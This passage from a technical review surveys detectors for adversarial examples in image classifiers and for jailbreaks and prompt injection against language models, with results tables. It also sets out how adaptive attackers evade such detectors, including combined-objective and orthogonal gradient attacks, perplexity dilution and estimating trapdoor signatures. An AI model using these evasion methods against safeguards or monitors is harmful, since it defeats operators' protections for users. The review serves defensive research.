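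Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score separately for each attack, dataset and model, so an operator who must use a single threshold should expect lower scores. They did not test an attacker who knows about the blocks. Such an attacker could compute gradients through the protected model and the blocks together, and would not have to fool an independent second model.

*A Few Large Shifts* looks for a different sign in the inner layers. It assumes that an attack's effect on the features grows sharply across a few consecutive layers instead of building up evenly. The modules that reconstruct earlier features are meant to expose these jumps. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes SFAD, a detector that also uses the protected model's features but ends by comparing its label with the classifier's. The lower limit on false alarms therefore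 applies to SFAD too.

### Several control models

An operator can also use more than one control. Rouhani and colleagues proposed running several defender modules in parallel with the protected model. The false positive rate then depends on how many modules must flag an input before the system does. Suppose each of four modules wrongly flags 2% of clean inputs, independently of the others. If one flag is enough, the system flags 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of clean inputs. If two are required, the rate drops to about 0.2%, but the system misses attacks that only one module flags. In practice the modules' errors will overlap, because an unusual or blurred picture is difficult for all of them, so the first rate will be lower than 7.8% and the second higher than 0.2%.

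Feldsar and colleagues used this kind of voting on MNIST, where their best label-comparison system flagged an image only if two surrogates both disagreed with the network. It caught 91% of the successful attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.45%.

The same comparison works for speech recognition, where the output is a sentence instead of a label. The detector gives one recording to several recognisers and measures how far their transcripts differ, for instance by counting the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into another. If two recognisers output "turn on the kitchen light" and "turn on the kitchen lights", one word in five differs, so the distance is 0.2. If an attack makes the protected recogniser output "open the front door" while the other still outputs "turn on the kitchen light", changing the five-word transcript into the other takes four edits,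 so the distance is 0.8.

Recognisers often disagree about names, accents and background noise in ordinary recordings, so requiring identical transcripts wouldn't work. A threshold on the distance between transcripts allows for these disagreements, but it also lets an attack pass when the other recognisers produce a sentence close enough to the attacker's. A single word can change the meaning of a short command. "Lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" are only 0.25 apart, so a threshold loose enough for everyday mistakes could miss an attack that changes the first into the second.

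## Training a detector, or the model itself, to separate clean from attacked inputs

Most of the detectors described so far check for an inconsistency that their designers chose in advance, such as two models disagreeing about a picture. An operator can instead make adversarial examples, label them along with a set of clean samples, and train a network to tell the two apart. Three research groups published detectors of this type in early 2017. The detectors differ mainly in where they sit.

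### An extra class, a second classifier or a branch

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier and made adversarial examples against it from the training images. Then they trained a new classifier on the original and adversarial images, with one extra class for all the adversarial ones, so a classifier for the ten digits has eleven classes. Each training batch was two thirds clean and one third adversarial.

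On MNIST, a classifier trained this way on FGSM examples caught more than 99.7% of new ones at the tested sizes of 0.2 and above, and one trained on JSMA examples caught 83.8%. It put about 0.5% of clean digits in the adversarial class, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On Android apps, the model with the extra class detected few JSMA attacks, but the attacker had to alter 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. On medical data with only five measurements per sample, a logistic regression with the extra class still misclassified 87.2% of the strongest attacks, compared with 0.7% for a small neural network. A simple model may lack the capacity to learn an extra class that surrounds the others.

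*Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) left the protected model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to label inputs as clean or adversarial. The classifier learned from clean images and attacked versions of them. Its accuracy was about 99% or higher on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) added a small detector network that branches off an inner layer of the protected model. They trained the protected model as usual and made one adversarial example from each training image. They then froze the model's weights and trained only the detector, which outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. Unlike the small networks in the previous section that learn from clean images alone, this detector needs attacked samples for training. For most attacks, it worked best at a middle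 layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but still have the full spatial resolution.

On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues allowed changes of only 1 to 4 levels per colour value in the L-infinity attacks. Even so, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. (The test sets were half clean and half attacked, so guessing would score 50%.)

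### Learning the marks of the training attack

These detectors learn whatever separates the two groups in the training data, which need not be a property that all attacks share. Gong and colleagues show this with a simple experiment. They trained their detector on CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had changed by 0.03 per colour value, then varied the size of the change:

| Change per colour value | Attacked images caught |
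|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% |

The detector misses almost every attack weaker than the ones it learned from. A likely reason is that FGSM moves nearly every value up or down by the same amount. In an even patch of sky where every red value is 120, a change of 0.03 (about 8 levels) leaves a mixture of values near 112 and 128. A detector that has learned to detect jumps of 16 levels may miss the jumps of 5 that a change of 0.01 produces.

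Detection also depends on which attack the detector was trained on. Gong and colleagues' detector caught over 99% of FGSM examples after training on FGSM but did poorly on JSMA, and the same happened with the attacks swapped. When they trained it on a mixture, it caught over 99% of both. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, only the classifier trained on FGSM did poorly on the other attack. It caught 9.63% of JSMA examples, while the classifier trained on JSMA caught 96.6% of FGSM examples with a change of 0.275.

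Metzen and colleagues suggest that detectors generalise best between similar attacks, and from stronger or subtler attacks to weaker or less subtle ones. This rule of thumb fits many of these results. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate against all five attacks tested, while one trained on FGSM was only 61% accurate against the L2 version of DeepFool. But the rule is not reliable, because on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly.

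Training on the subtlest attack can also fail outright. In the ImageNet test, one detector trained on an iterative L2 attack with a small budget did no better than chance against that same attack. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the budget, reached 78% on the small-budget version, so that version left a signal that the first detector had not learned to detect.

The clean training examples can also limit a detector. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for physics data trained on simulated events, some clean and some adversarial. The detector flagged some real, unmanipulated measurements as adversarial. At decision thresholds above 0.8, about 80% of clean events passed. A detector trained on simulated or neatly prepared inputs may therefore treat ordinary real inputs as attacks.

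### Stronger attacks and adaptive attacks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors, and each caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. They then ran a harder test with their own attack, still without trying to evade the detectors. On MNIST, after training on Carlini-Wagner examples, the extra class caught 98.5% and the separate classifier 98%. On CIFAR-10, both performed poorly, with the 40% false positive rate mentioned in the first section. The branch was difficult to train, and the best version caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 while flagging 28% of clean images.

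The adaptive attack defeated all three. For the extra class it needs no new method, because the attacker can attack the eleven-class model directly and aim for one of the ten real classes. For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one imaginary classifier with an extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the N real classes

G(x)_N₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ

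where Z_F(x) are the protected model's logits and Z_D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive if the detector considers the input adversarial. Suppose the protected model's highest logit is 8, for "gibbon". If Z_D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers Z_D(x) to −0.25, the extra class scores only 6, and the combined classifier answers "gibbon". An ordinary attack that makes G answer "gibbon" therefore fools the model and passes the detector at once. The multiplication keeps the extra score on a similar scale to the others, which makes the search much easier.

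The defences barely increased the change that an attacker had to make:

| Detector | Dataset | Average L2 change, no detector | Average L2 change, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Branch | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The increase for the branch looks large in relative terms, at 34%, but the attacked pictures were still indistinguishable from the originals.

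Gong and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attack and concluded that the detector withstood it. They made adversarial examples against the protected model, then altered them with a gradient-sign attack on the detector, which still flagged all of them. Carlini and Wagner attacked the same design by searching for inputs that fooled the model and the detector together, and they succeeded every time. The earlier attack was weak, so its failure was little evidence that the detector was robust.

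Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either, evidently because two detectors that learn the same task from similar data are fooled by similar inputs. Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's extra-class model on half of the training data and gave the attacker the other half, along with an extra-class model trained on it. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had the extra class.

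### Training the detector against attacks on itself

If a detector learns the marks of the attacks it has seen, one obvious remedy is to show it attacks designed to evade it. Metzen and colleagues already tried this in 2017. Their attacker maximises

(1 − σ) · L_model + σ · L_detector

where L_model is large if the protected model is wrong, L_detector is large if the detector considers the attacked input clean, and σ sets the balance. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a change of only one level per colour value, the original detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

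They then trained a new detector against this attacker. For each batch, they generated new attacks on the current version of the detector for about half the images, choosing σ at random. This detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ they tested. That is a real improvement, but a detector that misses 40% of attacks and flags 20% of clean images would also score 70% on a balanced test.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report far better results for their method, RADAR. They keep the protected model fixed and train a detector, a full-sized image classifier with two outputs, first on ordinary PGD examples and then on adaptive ones. Each training step attacks the model and the current detector together, adds the resulting images to a batch of clean ones, and updates the detector.

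RADAR uses stronger adaptive attacks than Metzen and colleagues did. Selective PGD (SPGD) changes the image to fool only the network it has not yet fooled. Orthogonal PGD (OPGD) removes the part of each step that lies along the other network's gradient, so that progress against one network does not undo progress against the other. The table shows averages over six detectors. The success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goals when the detector's false positive rate is 5%.

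| Dataset and attack | AUC before | AUC after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OPGD | 13% | 98% | 84% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, SPGD | 12% | 98% | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN, OPGD | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN, SPGD | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |

Before this training, every detector had an AUC of 100% against ordinary PGD, so testing only that attack would not have revealed that nearly all the adaptive attacks succeeded on SVHN. When Lapid and colleagues paired the trained detectors with protected models that had not been used to train them, most pairs had an AUC of 99% or more.

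These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and larger changes are easier to detect. At smaller budgets, OPGD's success rate rose to as much as 17% for some detectors on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, though it stayed at 0% on SVHN. The stated step size of 0.03 is almost half the budget, so a search with smaller steps might find adversarial inputs that this one missed. Most importantly, the detectors were trained on OPGD, and the adaptive tests used OPGD and its close relative SPGD, so the detectors may have learned features specific to these attacks, just as the 2017 detectors learned features specific to FGSM.

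Lapid and colleagues observe that the attacker's loss levels off at a much higher value after the training, and take this as a sign that the detector has become harder to fool. It could also mean that the detector's gradients no longer guide the attacker's search well, in which case an attack that relies less on them might still succeed. They also write that the method avoids the usual trade-off with accuracy on clean images because the protected model doesn't change. The model's own accuracy does stay the same, but the system can still fail on clean images if the detector rejects them. If it rejects 5% of clean images, the users who sent those images don't get an answer.

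### FeatureLens and the claim to generalise

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, try to avoid learning the marks of one attack by giving the detector much less to learn from. Instead of an image with thousands of values, it receives 51 numbers:

- Nine describe the picture's frequencies, for instance how much of its energy lies in fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe its gradients, which here means changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels.
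- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the picture is from a clean reference set, using the maximum mean discrepancy.

A small classifier then decides whether the picture is adversarial. Its versions have about 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, and none uses the protected model. The best version, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. Its accuracy was between 99.5% and 99.85% when it was tested on the same attack it was trained on.

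Yang and colleagues also trained on one attack and tested on the others, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. XGBoost's average accuracy on the other attacks was 92.4% after training on FGSM, 94.7% after PGD, 95.5% after Carlini-Wagner and 98.1% after DAmageNet. Two earlier detectors in the same test averaged no more than 86%. These results are much better than the near-total failures of 2017, and it is plausible that a few broad statistics carry over to new attacks better than patterns learned from raw pixels.

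The lowest result was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC in that test was still 99.19%, so most of the errors came from a badly placed threshold, as with the noise-sensitivity detector in the first section.

Yang and colleagues' proof that a straight line can separate clean from attacked images in the space of the 51 features covers only one clean image and its attacked copy at a time. Some line always separates two distinct points, so the proof does not show that one boundary works for all images, which a detector needs. Yang and colleagues also state that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, although their tables include detectors trained on it.

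The 99.7% for Carlini-Wagner examples is surprising too, since that attack looks for the smallest change that works and the features summarize the whole picture. Anyone repeating the test should check that the clean and attacked files went through the same resizing and compression, because the classifier could easily pick up a difference in processing.

None of the attacks in these tests tried to evade FeatureLens. Its features don't depend on the protected model, so the only thing an attacker would need from the operator's system to compute them is the exact reference set. An adaptive attack would have to keep the 51 features within their normal range, but it could change thousands of colour values to do so, which gives the attacker a lot of freedom.

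### Trapdoors that attract the attack

An operator can also change the protected model so that attacks leave a mark the operator already knows. Shan and colleagues did this in 2020 with trapdoors, backdoors that the model's owner plants.

The model's owner chooses a faint pattern for a class, say "gibbon", and adds it to copies of pictures from other classes. The model then trains on the clean pictures with their correct labels and on the marked copies labelled "gibbon", so it learns the pattern as a shortcut to that label. An attacker who follows the model's gradients to find a small change that produces "gibbon" is likely to find this shortcut, because it is the easiest route to the label.

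After training, the owner runs marked pictures through the model, averages their features in an inner layer, and stores the average as the trapdoor's signature. The detection score of a new input is the cosine similarity between its features f(x) and the signature s:

score(x) = f(x) · s / (‖f(x)‖ ‖s‖)

Suppose the signature is (3, 0, 4). An attacked image with features (6, 1, 7) scores 0.99, while a clean image with features (1, 8, 1) scores 0.17. The owner uses clean images to set a threshold and flags any input that scores above it. The detector therefore looks for inputs close to a stored attack, whereas the usual comparison with a reference set looks for inputs far from stored clean samples. Training the detector doesn't require examples of real attacks.

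Shan and colleagues reported high detection rates for standard attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. However, the method depends on the attacker taking the shortcut. A trapdoored model still has its natural weaknesses, and an adversarial example that exploits one of them may not resemble the signature.

### The Taboo Trap

The Taboo Trap, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses limits instead of a planted pattern. The owner runs the training data through a trained model, records how large the values in its inner layers become, and sets limits for some of them. The model then trains further with a penalty for exceeding the limits, for example

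penalty(x) = λ · Σ max(0, aᵢ(x) − tᵢ), summed over the chosen values

where aᵢ(x) is an inner value, tᵢ is its limit, and λ controls the weight of the penalty. After this training, clean inputs should rarely exceed any limit. An attack that pushes the model into unfamiliar behaviour often will, and this triggers the alarm.

With limits of 4, 6 and 5, for instance, the system flags an input that produces 2.8, 6.7 and 4.4 because the second value exceeds its limit. The model computes these values anyway, so detection adds only a few comparisons. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small devices that face large-scale, low-effort attacks. More limits make evasion harder but also add false alarms. If each of 1,000 limits wrongly flags 0.01% of clean inputs, together they could flag up to 10%.

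A later version, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (2020), guarantees detection of adversarial examples, but only for changes of certain L-infinity sizes. This requires showing that no such change can both produce a wrong answer and keep every value within its limit, which tests with known attacks can't do. The guarantee also assumes that clean inputs in use have the same distribution as the training data, so it can become outdated, as a reference set can.

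### What the secret is worth

Trapdoors and the ordinary Taboo Trap both rely on information the owner can keep from the attacker. Shumailov and colleagues compare the choice of limits to a cryptographic key. The design can be public, and each copy of the model can have different limits, so an attacker who learns to evade one copy may still set off the alarm on another. These copies differ more deliberately than the two detectors in Carlini and Wagner's transfer test, which differed only in their training data.

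But a model's key is harder to protect than a password. Anyone who obtains the weights can run clean images through the model and estimate which inner values stay unusually low. Trapdoors also work by drawing attacks towards the signature, so an attacker with a copy of the model can run many ordinary attacks and average the features of the results to estimate the signature without seeing the original pattern.

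An attacker who knows the mark can search for an input that produces the wrong label while keeping its similarity to the signature low, or its inner values below the limits. The defence then helps only by making it harder to satisfy both conditions within the budget. The owner can replace the mark, but that means retraining the model, and the new mark is secure only until the attacker obtains the new weights. By contrast, a certified guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the limits, if it truly covers every change of a given size.

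In 2020, Carlini published a partial break of trapdoors. His attack evaded the basic version without changing images more than the original tests had allowed. The break was partial because it did not cover the amended version that Shan and colleagues produced in response. Later adaptive attacks were also effective against trapdoors. Lapid and colleagues report that, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, a trapdoor defence safely handled 0% of OPGD attacks with a false positive rate of 5%, and 8% when the detector was allowed to flag half of all clean images.

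## The same comparisons applied to text prompts

An attacker can change a pixel's red value from 120 to 121, but a word has no neighbouring value. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens. A limit such as 8/255 therefore has no direct counterpart in text. An operator could count the edited characters instead, but the count is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Changing "Do pay this invoice" to "Don't pay this invoice" adds only three characters but reverses the meaning. Translating the sentence into French keeps the meaning, even though nearly every word changes.

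Often there is no clean original either. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse, and the attacker may write it from scratch. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataSentinel* how this differs from an adversarial example. An altered picture of a panda makes the classifier do the same task wrongly, whereas injected text can give a model a different task.

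*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) distinguishes token-level jailbreaks from semantic ones. The best-known token-level attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses a computer search to find a string of tokens to append to the request, and the string usually looks like gibberish. A semantic jailbreak is fluent text, such as a role-play, whose harmful content lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. Many detectors work well on token-level jailbreaks but poorly on semantic ones.

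### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a second language model as its control. Unlike the control models for images, this one doesn't answer the input. It estimates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ), summed over t = 1, …, n

The filter flags a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. These invented probabilities show the difference between a fluent sentence and random-looking tokens:

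| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The train was late | 0.1, 0.01, 0.2, 0.05 | 18 |
| train )] Tues wimble | 0.0001, 0.00001, 0.0005, 0.0002 | 10,000 |

A perplexity of 18 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among 18 equally likely tokens.

A short string of gibberish can be hard to detect in a long prompt because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 18 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 64. Some filters therefore compute perplexity in short windows. A window covering just the last 20 tokens of this prompt would still score 10,000.

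The early results were encouraging. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the plain and the windowed filter both flagged every prompt that the search had produced. But a perplexity filter can't detect a harmful request in plain English. Both filters passed every request in AdvBench, a collection of such requests, because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity among them.

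Pratap and colleagues tested a filter on fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, and it flagged none in 3,000 records. The whole collection has only 100 prompts, which they ran on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the result is weaker evidence than the number of records suggests. It also follows partly from their definition, since they call a prompt semantic only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range. Still, these prompts were public, so an operator should expect to receive some like them.

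A perplexity filter's false positive rate depends on what users normally send. Google's researchers note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. They set their threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on clean emails, but that rate holds only for similar emails. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary correspondence may flag a much larger share of messages in a mailbox full of source code.

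### Altered copies of a prompt

*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a text counterpart of feature squeezing. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are jailbroken. This relies on GCG strings being fragile. Inserting 10% more characters into a string, or overwriting a contiguous 10% of it, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

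Suppose a random change breaks the attack in a share α of the copies. With five copies, the vote goes against the attack if at least three are broken, which has a probability of

10α³(1 − α)² + 5α⁴(1 − α) + α⁵

At α = 0.8 the probability is 94%, but at α = 0.2 it is 6%. Voting therefore helps only if most changes break the attack. A model can usually still understand a fluent role-play with a few typing errors, so α is likely to be low for semantic jailbreaks. In one of Pratap and colleagues' case studies, changing characters even raised the attack's success rate.

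Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, measured SmoothLLM as a detector on four open language models. These are its AUCs:

| Model | GCG | Average over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.4% | 57.8% |

On three of the four models, the average was only slightly better than chance. Against an attack called DrAttack on Llama 2, the AUC was 18%, well below chance. Strong image attacks caused the same kind of reversal with feature squeezing.

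In another test by the same researchers, SmoothLLM caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged 6% of ordinary prompts. A detector with those rates must have an AUC of at least 89%, but the table lists 55.1% for GCG on Llama 2, which was apparently the model in both tests. The two tests used harmless prompts from different collections, which may explain some of the gap. If so, a false positive rate measured on one collection does not reliably predict the rate on another.

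Stronger alterations break more attacks but also damage ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaces random typing errors with rewrites that should keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. These rewrites damage ordinary prompts less, but a good paraphrase of a semantic jailbreak may keep its harmful meaning.

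*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the protected model's answers with one another. By default, it makes eight altered copies of the prompt, for instance by inserting punctuation or translating the prompt into another language and back. It turns the model's answer to each copy into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and scales each answer's row of similarities to add up to 1. It flags the prompt if the KL divergence between any two rows reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5.

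Suppose the first two of three answers have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The scaled rows are (0.48, 0.43, 0.10), (0.43, 0.48, 0.10) and (0.14, 0.14, 0.71), and the largest divergence between them is about 1.1, far above the threshold. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.95, the largest divergence would be 0.0009. Answers also agree if the model refuses every copy, so the detector flags that case separately.

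The text dataset contained 4,000 attacks of 12 types and 6,000 ordinary questions. JailGuard classified 86% of these prompts correctly, compared with 60% for a detector that never flags anything. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions was just over 80%, so nearly one in five may have raised a false alarm. One cause of false alarms is that a small alteration can turn a word into a different one, such as "form" into "from", which changes the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tuned the mix of alterations on 70% of their dataset, and they caution that the performance may not hold for attacks outside the dataset.

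JailGuard also works on prompts that combine text and images, but its false alarms can be worse there. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on harmless prompts with alarming content, it flagged 44.5% of them on the LLaVA model and 23.6% on Qwen-VL.

Erase-and-Check, another defence Pratap and colleagues audited, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attacker has appended 20 tokens, one of these versions is the harmful request alone, which the filter should recognise. One flagged version is enough to reject the prompt, so each extra version raises the chance of a false alarm, as each extra control model does. Deleting more tokens made no difference to the fluent jailbreaks in the audit, because they had no appended string to remove.

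*MELON* (2025) detects attacks on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, by looking for similarity between two runs rather than difference. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked, compares the embeddings of the tool calls from both runs, and raises an alarm if two are too similar. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox should not try to send money in either run. If it tries to do so in both, the instruction probably came from one of the emails, because the retrieved text is the only likely source of the same action in both runs.

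### Distance to stored prompts

The detector in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) stores the embeddings of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. Its score for a new prompt x is the highest cosine similarity to any of them:

s(x) = max over stored prompts c of f(x) · c

where f(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length 1 like the stored ones. As with trapdoors, a high score is suspicious. The embedding model handles many languages and should place sentences with the same meaning close together, so English examples may help to detect a prompt in another language. But similarity of topic can also cause false alarms. A question about baking a bomb-shaped cake may be close to a stored question about bombs.

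Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed their detector, MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), with such questions in mind. It stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. In every layer of the protected model, it sorts these 1,600 prompts by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If these are the ten nearest overall, the average is 5.5. If 40 malicious prompts are closer than all ten, it is 45.5.

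A harmless prompt should have low ranks in every layer. A jailbreak tends to be close to malicious prompts in some layers and to move towards benign ones in others, as the disguise takes effect. An anomaly detector learns the usual sequence of ranks from benign prompts alone and flags sequences that deviate from it. MTK's average AUC over the ten attacks ranged from 92.3% to 95.3% across the four language models.

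The next table shows how three detectors did on GCG attacks, ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts with alarming words. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

SelfDefend's false positive rate on the alarming prompts was still 26% after the researchers added similar prompts to its training data. A test with only ordinary prompts would have made it look like the best of the three.

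MTK's 2% may be optimistic, because a quarter of its stored benign prompts came from OR-Bench, the collection of alarming but harmless prompts also used for the test. Some of its stored malicious prompts came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests inside the test jailbreaks. This second overlap probably matters less. When the researchers drew the benign and malicious prompts from one dataset each, the average AUC was 88%, and AdvBench did about as well as another source of malicious prompts.

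### A control task with a known answer

Known-answer detection checks text for prompt injection by giving a language model a task whose answer is already known. The operator tells the model to repeat a random secret key once and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from a film review. The detection model ignores the sentence and returns the key, DGDSGNH. In the contaminated version, the attacker adds an instruction to classify the sentiment of a second review. The model outputs "negative" instead of the key, so the detector flags the text. The key can't be wrong, unlike a control model's reference answer for an image, but the detection model may fail to repeat it for reasons unrelated to an attack.

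Their own detector, DataSentinel, fine-tunes the detection model to be *more* easily taken over. The training minimises

−(average loss on contaminated texts) + β · (average loss on clean texts)

where the loss is low if the model returns the key, and β balances the two goals. The model thus learns to lose the key when a text contains an instruction and to return it otherwise. Training alternates between updating the model and generating new injected texts against it, as in the adaptive training of image detectors.

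The detectors were tested on seven short language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with Mistral 7B as the detection model and Llama 3 8B as the protected one. The table gives the range over the tasks. The misses are for NeuralExec, an attack that optimises the injected text.

| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on embeddings | 0–73% | 24–31% |
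| Asking the model whether the text contains instructions | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Known-answer detection | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Asking the model directly was almost useless because it answered yes to nearly everything. The known-answer task worked much better with the same model.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors against attackers who knew the detector. Four earlier detectors caught 0% to 28% of attacks, and MTK caught 76% to 85%. Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel against attackers who likewise knew the detector. It missed 87% of optimised attacks when the injected task was the same as the application's own, but at most 6% of attacks in all other cases. When the tasks are the same, a text can mislead the model without containing any foreign instruction, so the attack becomes an ordinary adversarial example.

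Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable to DataSentinel. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, covers eight application areas and both direct injection, in the user's message, and indirect injection, in material a tool retrieves. *LongPIBench* (2026) uses long documents (paper reviews, job applications, emails and code).

| Test of DataSentinel | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
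|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, short tasks | 0–1% | 0–7% |
| *AlignSentinel*, direct | 18–66% | 31–73% |
| *AlignSentinel*, indirect | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| *LongPIBench*, paper reviews | 100% | 0% |
| *LongPIBench*, job applications | 99% | 0% |
| *LongPIBench*, emails | 77% | 14% |

Plain known-answer detection flagged every clean document in all four categories, so its perfect detection rate on paper reviews doesn't show that it can tell attacked reviews from clean ones. A likely reason is that the detection model fails to return the key when a document is long, even if nobody has tampered with it. The embedding classifier flagged no clean documents but missed every attack on the reviews, applications and emails.

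Liu and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions also cause false alarms. If a user pastes in a report and adds "summarise only the second half", the detector can't determine from the text alone whether the user or an attacker wrote that instruction. This may explain some of the high rates for direct injection, where instructions are a normal part of the input.

DataSentinel did better in *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test on agents that browse the web. It was among the best text detectors and had few false alarms, but its detection rate ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the attack. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), it caught only 38.3% of the queries, which try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it had caught every example of PLeak, an optimised attack with the same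 goal. Many of the newer queries simply ask for the instructions, so a detector trained to find a hijacked task may not flag them.

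## How attackers who know the detector defeat it, and how to test for this

DataSentinel did much worse in other researchers' later tests than in its developers' own. Image detectors have a longer history of doing worse when retested, usually because the later tests used attacks designed to evade the detector. A detection score is computed from the input, just like the model's loss, so an attacker who can compute it can search for images that keep it low.

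An oblivious attack doesn't take the detector's score into account, so its search may push an image's features into an unusual region or make two models disagree. A high detection rate against such an attack shows that the images it produced look unusual, but not that every image that fools the model must.

### One objective for both goals

An adaptive attacker usually combines the two goals in a single objective and looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

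L_model(x′, t) + λ · L_detector(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the model to output the wrong class t. L_model is low if the protected model classifies the image as t, L_detector is low if the detector classifies the image as clean, and λ (lambda) is the weight on L_detector. At λ = 0, the attack is an ordinary oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner's penalty for low density and Han and colleagues' attack on two models at once are variants of this objective with different detector losses.

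Evading a detector as well as fooling the model makes the search harder than in an ordinary attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that an ordinary attack only has to search for a wrong answer, because the attacker can pull a stray image back inside the perturbation budget after every step. The attacker can't use a similar correction to get past a detector, so they have to search for an image that both produces a wrong answer and passes the detector. The weighted sum is a compromise between these two goals.

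Some detectors also lack a useful gradient. If a detector rounds colour values, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the rounded copy, so the gradient is zero. This makes evasive images harder to find but doesn't remove them. An attacker can often replace a step like this with a smooth approximation, or leave it out of the search and check afterwards which results still work.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

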